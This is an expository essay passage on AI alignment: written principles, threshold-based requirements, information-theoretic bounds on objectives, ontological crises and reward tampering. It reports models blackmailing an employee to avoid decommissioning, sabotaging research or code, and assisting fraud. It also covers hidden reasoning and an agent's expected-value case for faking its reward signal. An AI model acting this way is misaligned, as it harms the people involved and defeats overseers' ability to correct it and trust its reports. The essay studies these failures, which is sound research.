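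Many prohibitions depend on context too. "Don't reveal private information" should stop a robot from giving Ana's address to a stranger but not to an ambulance crew. "Don't write malware" leaves open whether to allow tools that security staff use to test their own systems. Cheng is most convincing about contradictions and factual errors, which one can check against logic or the world. For the rest, someone has to choose the prohibition and its exceptions. He would use prohibitions for safety and accuracy but keep preference data for helpfulness, creativity and tone, which he accepts may still need it.

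### Principles in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers already combine prohibitions, roles and explanations in written documents. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI made the change because more capable models will face situations their instructions don't cover and will need to understand people's intentions and values. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, a choice it discusses in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

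OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, but it gives some people's intentions priority over others'. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

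The Spec also warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model can offer its view of a user's idealised preferences as advice, but the decision stays with the user. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that predicted regret as a decision they have already made. A machine pursuing Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would do something close to treating its predictions as people's decisions.

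This passage argues that literal obedience fails when instructions don't anticipate a situation and that overriding people is paternalistic, so the model should inform their choice and then respect it. The argument starts from the premise that human agency matters, which OpenAI stipulates. OpenAI also stipulates the order of authority, in which instructions of the highest rank can come only from the Spec. The October revision moved a principle about controlling side effects from that rank to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, and it is hard to see how a derivation could have settled whether to make it. He also notes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases.

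Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. That emphasis complicates one of Cheng's main examples. Cheng presents Anthropic's earlier "constitutional" training method as a success for prohibitions, but a description of good character mostly sets out what to aim for rather than what to avoid. Like the Spec, the constitution stipulates which values matter. It also gives reasons that connect those values to conduct, and Anthropic tries to teach both the reasons and the conduct.

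### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether this helps. Their main evaluation puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can pursue its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one scenario, the model learns that an employee is about to decommission it, and it has emails that reveal his affair. It can blackmail him or let the shutdown proceed. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

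The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved across the three kinds of scenario. Dataset sizes are in tokens.

| Training data | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
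| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The second and third datasets both showed a model resisting temptation. In the third, the model also discussed its values and obligations, which made a large difference. In the last dataset, the dilemma belonged to a human user and the model only gave advice, yet this dataset achieved the same improvement as the larger set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

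Each piece of advice went through several drafts, and in the final step Claude rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. This result supports using the constitution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways at once.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related tests, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

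These results are evidence that models generalise better from explained principles than from examples of correct choices, but not that the principles are correct. A developer who supplied persuasive reasons for bad principles might also get behaviour that generalised well. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

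Later findings from 2026 are less encouraging. In July, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), for Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more of its reasoning without writing it down than earlier Claude models could. A model's stated reasons may therefore reveal less about why it acts.

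The advice experiment is compatible with Lindsey's assessment, since one method can carry over to a new setting even if most don't. But the case for written principles then depends on whether a model that follows them in training will follow them elsewhere, which can't be determined from the principles themselves.

### Many requirements, each with a threshold

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to measure this. They replace the single proxy with a large collection of proxies, each of which represents one requirement. A requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$ that measures failure, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. If $\mathcal{T}$ is a distribution over requirements, training looks for a system $h$ that minimises

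$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(h,x)\right]>\tau\ \right]$$

This is the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately while becoming worse at avoiding rare hazards. The same can happen to a system working in a kitchen that a toddler enters on 1% of evenings.

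| | Loss on ordinary evenings | Loss with a toddler present | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.109 |
| Robot B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| Acceptable loss | 0.15 | 0.20 | |

Robot A has the lower average loss, but it fails the toddler requirement completely. Robot B meets both requirements, so it is better under the new rule. Once a requirement is met, doing better on it doesn't count, so routine tidiness can't make up for danger to a child. The thresholds also reduce the pressure to exploit small errors in each proxy.

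However, the formula is still a single function to minimise, and it needs weights. If all requirements are equally likely to be drawn, a robot that fails one requirement about a toddler's safety scores better than one that fails two about folding napkins. Designers can make the safety requirement more likely to be drawn, but they then have to decide how much more weight to give it than the napkin requirements. Making some requirements absolute would avoid that trade-off but bring back the problems of specifying prohibitions.

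The proposal's main strength is that it offers a test of generalisation. Developers can train a system on some requirements and evaluate it on others that it has never seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. They then prove how much testing is enough to estimate the gap between the average score on the training requirements and the average on the whole population. To estimate it to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, their simplest method uses

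$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil\text{ new requirements and }k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right\rceil\text{ examples of each}$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the method needs 10 examples from each of 3,506 new requirements and the same number of examples from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when the error has to be very small.

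A large company could write thousands of requirements, particularly with AI assistance. But the guarantee assumes that requirements are drawn independently from a population that represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct one. If nobody thinks to include requirements about toddlers, both robots will pass every test, however many requirements the developers draw.

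## How much an objective must be told about people

A short derived objective leaves out far more than a requirement about toddlers. Yudkowsky's argument from the complexity of value suggests that a powerful machine would exploit such gaps, but it gives no estimate of how much information about people would be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound, in bits, on that amount.

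### Catastrophe as a score between two baselines

Their theory covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about, so it doesn't apply to rules about actions, such as a rule against resisting shutdown. The designers' true reward function $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. They can't write it down exactly, so the machine uses a proxy $\hat r$. The machine has a perfect model of its environment and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

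Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, because it has too little information about the world to do anything extreme. The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the highest expected true reward that a policy can earn with no information about people or the environment. It represents the world before anyone deploys the machine.

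Suppose a superintelligent robot has a random objective, such as an untrained network that scores its camera images. The robot would rearrange the world to produce whichever images score highest, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people live in. The best expected true reward from such an objective is the *primordial value*, $\overline V$. A machine's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

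This definition of "catastrophic" is broader than the everyday one. If designers set the threshold at $V_0$, a machine that left people slightly worse off than before would count as catastrophic. The definition is most useful when $\overline V$ and the threshold are both well below $V_0$.

### The lower bound

The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures how many bits the proxy contains about the true reward. If the machine's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

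$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \geq\ \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

Here $b$ is $\overline V$ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that a random objective leads to. The *attainability* $p$ of an outcome is the chance that a capable machine could bring it about, averaged over the environments the machine might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest attainability.

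Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $b$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million. The bracketed term is $0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2(0.5/0.99)$, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by $p$ gives 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text.

| $b$ | $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p$ = 1 in a million | $p$ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 740 bits | 740,000 bits | 740 million bits |
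| 0.01 | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9,000 bits | 9 million bits | 9 billion bits |

Attainability matters much more than the baseline. Lowering $b$ from one in a hundred to one in a million roughly quadruples the requirement, but making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, a figure that can stand in for $b$. Suppose also that all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and that the environment makes exactly one group attainable. For a household robot, the groups might correspond to different combinations of who is at home, what is in the cupboards and which appliances work. The robot will find out which group it can attain,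 but its designers must fix the objective before they know.

The robot then brings about whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy score. For this to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in about half of the million groups. Without any information about which outcomes are safe, each group's highest-scoring outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits. Since knowing what is safe in one group doesn't help with any other, the designers have to supply this information separately for each group, which takes at least 2.33 million bits in total.

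### Objectives learned from data

The bound also applies to objectives learned from data. Marklund and colleagues treat everything the designers supply, including code, ratings and a written constitution, as a message that the machine uses to construct its proxy. A fixed-length message needs at least as many bits as the proxy contains about $r^*$. Letting the length vary would save at most about 23 bits in the example above.

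A rater's choice between two video clips conveys at most one bit, so a reward model built only from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. If raters gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, each choice would convey at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum would rise to 4.4 million.

Short measured objectives are much further from the requirement of 2.3 million bits. Picking one formula from a million candidates conveys at most 20 bits about what people value. Setting seven parameters, the number in Heitzig and Potham's objective, adds at most 224 bits if each takes 32. Without any other information from people, the total would be at most 244 bits, which is too small by a factor of nearly 10,000.

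A developer could collect 2.3 million bits fairly easily, but Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher. They consider a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here means everything the agent will observe in future, and describing just one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate is less convincing than the theorem. The number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes less than 7 bits, however long its full description is. Safe outcomes could be rare enough to justify the estimate of terabytes if most possible outcomes are meaningless noise. But a machine can't bring about most of that noise, which conflicts with the theorem's assumption that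 the true reward is independent of what is attainable.

### Whether one outcome reveals anything about another

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If so, we couldn't use the fact that Ana likes a kitchen with clean cups in the cupboard to predict whether she likes the same kitchen with one cup a centimetre further left. Real values aren't independent in this way, and reward models are useful because they generalise from examples people have rated to similar ones.

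A second theorem allows for some generalisation by dividing outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that $p$ is now the chance that a capable machine could bring about some outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may hardly help, because if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, a group is no easier to attain than any one of its members.

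That is plausible for groups of nearly identical outcomes but not for broad ones. On almost any evening, a capable robot could bring about an outcome where the cups are clean and nobody is hurt. If the easiest group were attainable half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 5 bits. So the theorem gives a large number only if people's values depend on many fine distinctions that the machine can't infer from one another. Yudkowsky's thought experiments give some reason to believe this, but it is a premise of the theorem.

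### How small an error can be

An objective can also contain nearly all the right information and still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models designers who can guarantee that a machine's values agree with human values in all but a small share of possible states. If people consider no state perfect, disagreement about a single state can allow a catastrophe, because the machine might score the worst state highest.

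One example is a railway junction with two switches. People score letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. A machine that agrees about the first three states but scores the crash at 1 will crash the trains. Twenty switches would give 1,048,576 states, so to rule out such a machine, designers would have to guarantee that their machine disagrees with people about fewer than one state in a million.

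Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. In a version with continuously varying states, they construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the human value function at its lowest point, and there is little reason to expect training to produce such a spike. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how likely such proxies are. A simplicity prior wouldn't settle this, it adds, because the choice of programming language can make the probability arbitrarily high or low.

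Other errors seem more natural, such as trading off the right values at the wrong rate. For example, a restaurant agent that correctly values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. So a complete list of what people value isn't enough without the rates at which they trade those things off.

Another natural error is to reward a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy that maximises this proxy stays in that state instead of continuing to the goal. Byrnes had a similar worry about machines that maximise people's power but never let them use it.

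### When a crude objective is good enough

All these results assume extremely strong optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker machine can do well with a crude proxy, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let $P_0$ be a harmless starting distribution over policies, and let $\hat f(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$. A machine under optimisation pressure $\lambda$ chooses policies with probability

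$$P_\lambda(\pi)\propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda\hat f(\pi)}$$

The same formula describes a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. However few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy lets the machine do better than $V_0$ at some pressure above zero. The proof requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others.

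Suppose a household robot initially carries cups carefully half the time, which is worth 0.8, and hurriedly the other half, which is worth 0.2. The proxy scores both correctly. About once in a thousand evenings, the robot instead locks everyone out of the kitchen so nobody can leave a cup on the table. This is worth −1, but the proxy scores it 1.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Carries carefully | Locks the kitchen | Expected true value |
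|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | −0.96 |

Moderate pressure makes the robot more careful, but strong pressure leads it to exploit the error. Designers can't tell from the theorem how much pressure to apply, because that depends on errors they don't know about. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting a machine's capability also limits the good it can do.

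How crude an objective can be also depends on how well things are going already. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two values, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, limited by resources to $2^x+2^y\leq20$. Maximising happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a society that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Neth shows more generally that maximising such a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if it ignores something whose complete loss no other gain could offset.

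Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until people notice things getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires much less information than writing a complete objective, but people have to notice in time, and the machine has to let them switch it off.

### Objectives that get their information from the world

A formal pointer such as QACI contains very little information about what people value, but the scores it assigns depend on people. Suppose a robot's objective is to follow the instructions in a note on the fridge. Its designers can write that objective without knowing the instructions, but once the robot has read the note, the scores the objective assigns depend on every word.

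Marklund and colleagues don't discuss formal pointers, but their assumptions seem to exclude them. If $\rho^*$ is the true environment, they assume

$$\hat r\perp\rho^*\mid r^*$$

This means that, given the true reward, the proxy's scores are independent of the environment. The fridge objective violates this assumption, because a different note would produce different scores even if Ana's values stayed the same. A defender of formal pointers can therefore deny the assumption, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Marklund and colleagues nearly concede this. They restrict their theory to objectives that designers specify before the machine learns about its environment, and they list learning from the environment as one way to reduce what designers must specify.

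Their model even implies that the environment contains information about people's values. If it contained none, then with independent rewards a random policy and a random objective would both lead to an average outcome, so the two baselines would be equal. The random policy can be much better only if ordinary behaviour tends to lead to outcomes that people like. This is true of the real world, since people have arranged their homes and cities to suit themselves. A machine that understood the world could learn something about people's values from those arrangements.

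Christiano's original definition could meet the bound in a different way, because it includes a detailed recording of a person's brain. A terabyte recording contains eight trillion bits, which is more than enough if a small fraction of them concern what the person values. But meeting the bound doesn't make an objective safe, because the bound is only a minimum.

The human-power objective also takes some of its content from the world, because the robot calculates people's power from a model of what they can do. But people's abilities reveal less about their values than a note or a brain does, so this reply is less useful to a defender of that objective.

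Even a formal pointer must include a rule for interpreting what it points to. For example, the note might be a joke, or Ana might have written it before she understood the problem. Interpretation is harder for PreDCA because it must infer someone's values from how their mind responds to situations. A proof shows that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine those values without further assumptions.

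### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help.

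Suppose Ana can choose tea or coffee every morning and always chooses tea. Three explanations fit equally well.

| Ana's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she chooses | What would please her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither matters |

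Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. The robot can't guarantee a small loss by being cautious either. Ana's reward is 2 lower if the robot serves the wrong drink than if it serves the right one. If the robot tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1 whichever drink she wants, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem, which implies that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

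Milder versions of the problem are common, though nobody seriously thinks that Ana hates tea and drinks it by mistake every day. If she buys cigarettes every Friday, she may want them, or she may want to quit and fail when the weekend starts. A machine that serves her will buy more cigarettes in the first case and help her stop in the second.

Preference data have the same ambiguity. The Bradley-Terry model can multiply the gap between two scores by a factor $\kappa$ for how rational the raters are. A gap of 1 with $\kappa=1$ predicts that 73% of raters will prefer careful carrying. So does a gap of −1 with $\kappa=-1$, which means that careful carrying is worse and raters tend to pick the worse option. Both reward models would do equally well on held-out comparisons. Developers choose the first because they assume that people usually prefer what is better for them, a very reasonable normative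 assumption that they can't infer from the ratings. So learning an objective from preferences requires normative assumptions, just as deriving one does.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a formal simplicity prior fails here, although scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Changing the sign of the reward and reversing the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so $(-p,-R)$ is about as simple as $(p,R)$. Either may be a few bits shorter, but which one depends on the programming language rather than on anything about Ana.

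They also argue that the reasonable explanation is more complex than some absurd ones. A program for any pair can also produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanation in the last row of the table adds almost nothing to that minimum, since it is a copy of Ana's behaviour with a reward of zero. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If all such details added 50 bits, a simplicity prior would favour the absurd explanation by about a quadrillion to one. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem.

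This second argument can be challenged, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Ana's goals and ways of thinking presumably cause her behaviour, so describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. In that case the absurd explanations would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they are built from a description of the behaviour. Similarly, a physicist could explain every observation with a law that lists every event in history, but a real law is shorter.

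The challenge seems fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about opposite signs. It also assumes that the shortest description of a brain would divide neatly into what the person wants and how they pursue it. If the description had twenty interacting parts, someone would still have to decide which of them the machine should serve and which it should correct.

Looking inside a person's mind can help an observer infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She might want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she might want Bob to win so that he will like her, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her internal algorithm would distinguish these cases, because it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first and from Bob's manner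 in the second. But an observer would have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those parts aren't labeled in the brain.

### How many assumptions it takes

The proof does not rule out that a few modest assumptions are enough. Kosoy's measure of agency, for instance, excludes the anti-rational explanation by counting a goal only when the person does better at it than a random policy would. That is a normative assumption, though few people would object to it.

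*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that how much a machine must be told about people depends on how separable preferences and biases are. On the optimistic view, people label a few examples, such as particular biases, and the machine uses them to interpret everything else people have written about preferences and mistakes. On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples don't separate them, so the machine would need to understand preferences before it could learn from books about them. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence wouldn't help if the categories are poorly defined.

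A reader of that post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose Ana buys cigarettes on Fridays but approves when the robot declines to buy them for her. Her preferences are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference may reveal a bias. The comparison could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but it can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

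Most practical methods make the stronger assumption that people follow a particular model of behaviour, such as choosing better options more often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the most common models. The assumption also has to be fairly accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the inferred gap is 6.9 if Ana picks tea 99.9% of the time, but 4.6 if she picks it 99% of the time. A slip of the hand once in a hundred mornings would therefore reduce the estimated strength of her preference by a third.

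Current language models have learned from much of the literature Armstrong had in mind, and they can usually explain why a Friday cigarette might be a lapse. This favours the optimistic view for familiar cases. But where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, someone has to choose whose labels to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an opposing argument.

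## Whether the objective keeps its meaning for a more capable agent

Even if designers agree on whose labels to use, they have to write the objective in concepts people have now. A machine that understands the world better than its designers may replace those concepts. It would then need a way to apply an objective that refers to things its world model no longer contains.

### Ontological crises

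Suppose designers tell a household robot to keep the bedroom at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the robot then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in its model at all. The robot can't score any outcome until it translates its goal into the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, because an agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists.

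The standard thought experiment is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since each of its carbon atoms is bonded to four others, and the goal avoids the complexity of human values. The essay *ontology identification* supposes that the machine has unlimited computing power and that its designers know only pre-nuclear physics. The machine can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

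When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, this machine looks for the simplest universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same results. That universe contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's camera sees. The machine then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer. It assigns no value to diamonds made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it is unclear what the machine would do to our world in the meantime.

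A person would conclude that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it. Nobody has a general formula for this step, which the essay calls *utility rebinding*. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, does it by hand for modern physics and allows a carbon nucleus any number of neutrons. This includes carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old definition couldn't distinguish the two, so a machine translating it could reasonably count carbon-14 or leave it out. Similar questions about human values are harder. Someone who cares about people and then learns that minds have parts has to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts. Translating an objective can therefore require new normative assumptions.

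Relativity creates another gap. At 87% of the speed of light, a traveller ages one year for every two that pass on Earth. If an objective counts years of happiness by Earth's clocks, putting a happy person on a ship at that speed doubles the score for each year they live. If it counts by the traveller's own clock, the trip doesn't change the score. Arbital's definition avoids this problem for diamond by measuring time along each atom's own path, but nobody could have written that definition before Einstein.

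De Blanc proposes a way to translate objectives automatically. If $U$ scores the states of the old model, and $\phi(s_0\mid s_1)$ is the probability that state $s_1$ of the new model corresponds to state $s_0$ of the old one, the new utility function is

$$U'(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}\phi(s_0\mid s_1)\,U(s_0)$$

The agent chooses $\phi$, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts as accurately as possible what the other says about the effects of actions and about sensor readings. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation he found gives these scores:

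| Original goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third of four squares | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal keeps its meaning. The second, which is not in his paper, becomes a preference for the fourth of five squares. This is a sensible guess, but it may not be what the designers meant.

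The method works here because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. Atoms and quantum fields differ much more. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. Letting the machine ask its programmers would help, but it would first have to identify them in its new model of the world. If its objective defines programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, nothing in the new model will fit that definition.

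A crisis like this would probably come long before an AI discovered new physics. A realistic machine would represent an aeroplane as wings in one calculation and as atoms in another, and it might change how it represents diamond whenever it found a more efficient representation. Small errors in translating its goals between representations may also be more dangerous than large ones, because people are more likely to notice if its goals become bizarre.

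Learned objectives have a milder form of this problem. A reward model that scores text still returns a number after theories of physics change, though the number may be a poor guide to unfamiliar outcomes. Language models are also trained on text that shows how people reinterpreted words like "atom" after past discoveries, which should help with similar new cases.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty that can arise without any scientific discovery. People care about things they infer rather than sense, such as whether a friend is happy. Statisticians call these *latent variables*. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of the latent variables in people's own world models, so a machine has to find what corresponds to these variables in its own model, and sometimes nothing does.

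Suppose Ana wants her late grandmother's spirit to be at peace. The robot's world model contains a grave, some photographs and Ana's memories, but no spirit. The robot could tend the grave, comfort Ana or ignore the wish, and the wish itself doesn't determine which is right. It could also try to make Ana believe that her grandmother is at peace, since its model includes beliefs. But if it treated all her wishes this way, it would satisfy her wish for a friend to be happy by lying to her about the friend.

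Preference data have this problem too. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank two possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the two about equally. Because the ranking reflects only how the pictures look, it badly misrepresents what the person cares about.

Because of these difficulties, Orthogonal's researchers built QACI around stored files, which they consider easier to locate than diamonds are to define. If the person answering QACI's question wanted diamonds, the machine would make them, and that person would work out what counts as a diamond. For a similar reason, Kosoy thinks aligning a machine with human values may be easier than getting it to copy a strawberry cell by cell. A machine can look for human values in the people who hold them, but nobody has copying strawberries as a goal.

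A string of bits stays the same when an agent's understanding of physics changes, but finding the file that holds it still depends on physics. On Ana's laptop, a file is a pattern of electric charge that represents ones and zeros only by convention, and QACI's search programs have to recover that convention from a description of the whole universe. A critic of Orthogonal's plan added that a machine's understanding of mathematics might change too. That seems less worrying, because mathematicians who disagree about foundations still agree about what most ordinary programs output.

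Orthogonal's researchers want an objective that becomes correct once an agent is capable enough, whereas most objectives may stop being correct past some level of capability. The drawback is that tests on weaker agents would then provide little evidence about whether the objective works.

### Acting on the measurement

An objective defined over a machine's own inputs avoids ontological crises because the possible camera images and reward signals stay the same whatever the machine learns about physics. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it.

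In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied idealised agents with unlimited computing power and access to a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any input it chooses.

| Agent | What it wants | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Yes |
| Goal seeker | Observations that indicate success | Yes |
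| Prediction seeker | Observations it can predict | Yes |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that teach it about the world | No |

The knowledge seeker ignores the box because it learns nothing from observations it made up. Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can alter an agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

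*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that an agent that only maximises reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. But that wouldn't apply to an agent that models its own code as part of the world, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner does.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explain how a learning agent might come to tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far doesn't show whether its goal is a high number on the box or a high number in the camera's view. It could find out by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

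Suppose the agent earns 0.7 a day by working honestly, has 1,000 days left, and gives only a 10% probability to the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera's reading. Trying the paper for a day has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.6 less than a day of honest work. If the test works, the agent gains an extra 0.3 on each of the remaining 999 days. The expected benefit is therefore about 30, and the test would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.23%. The test will work, because the reward does come from the camera.

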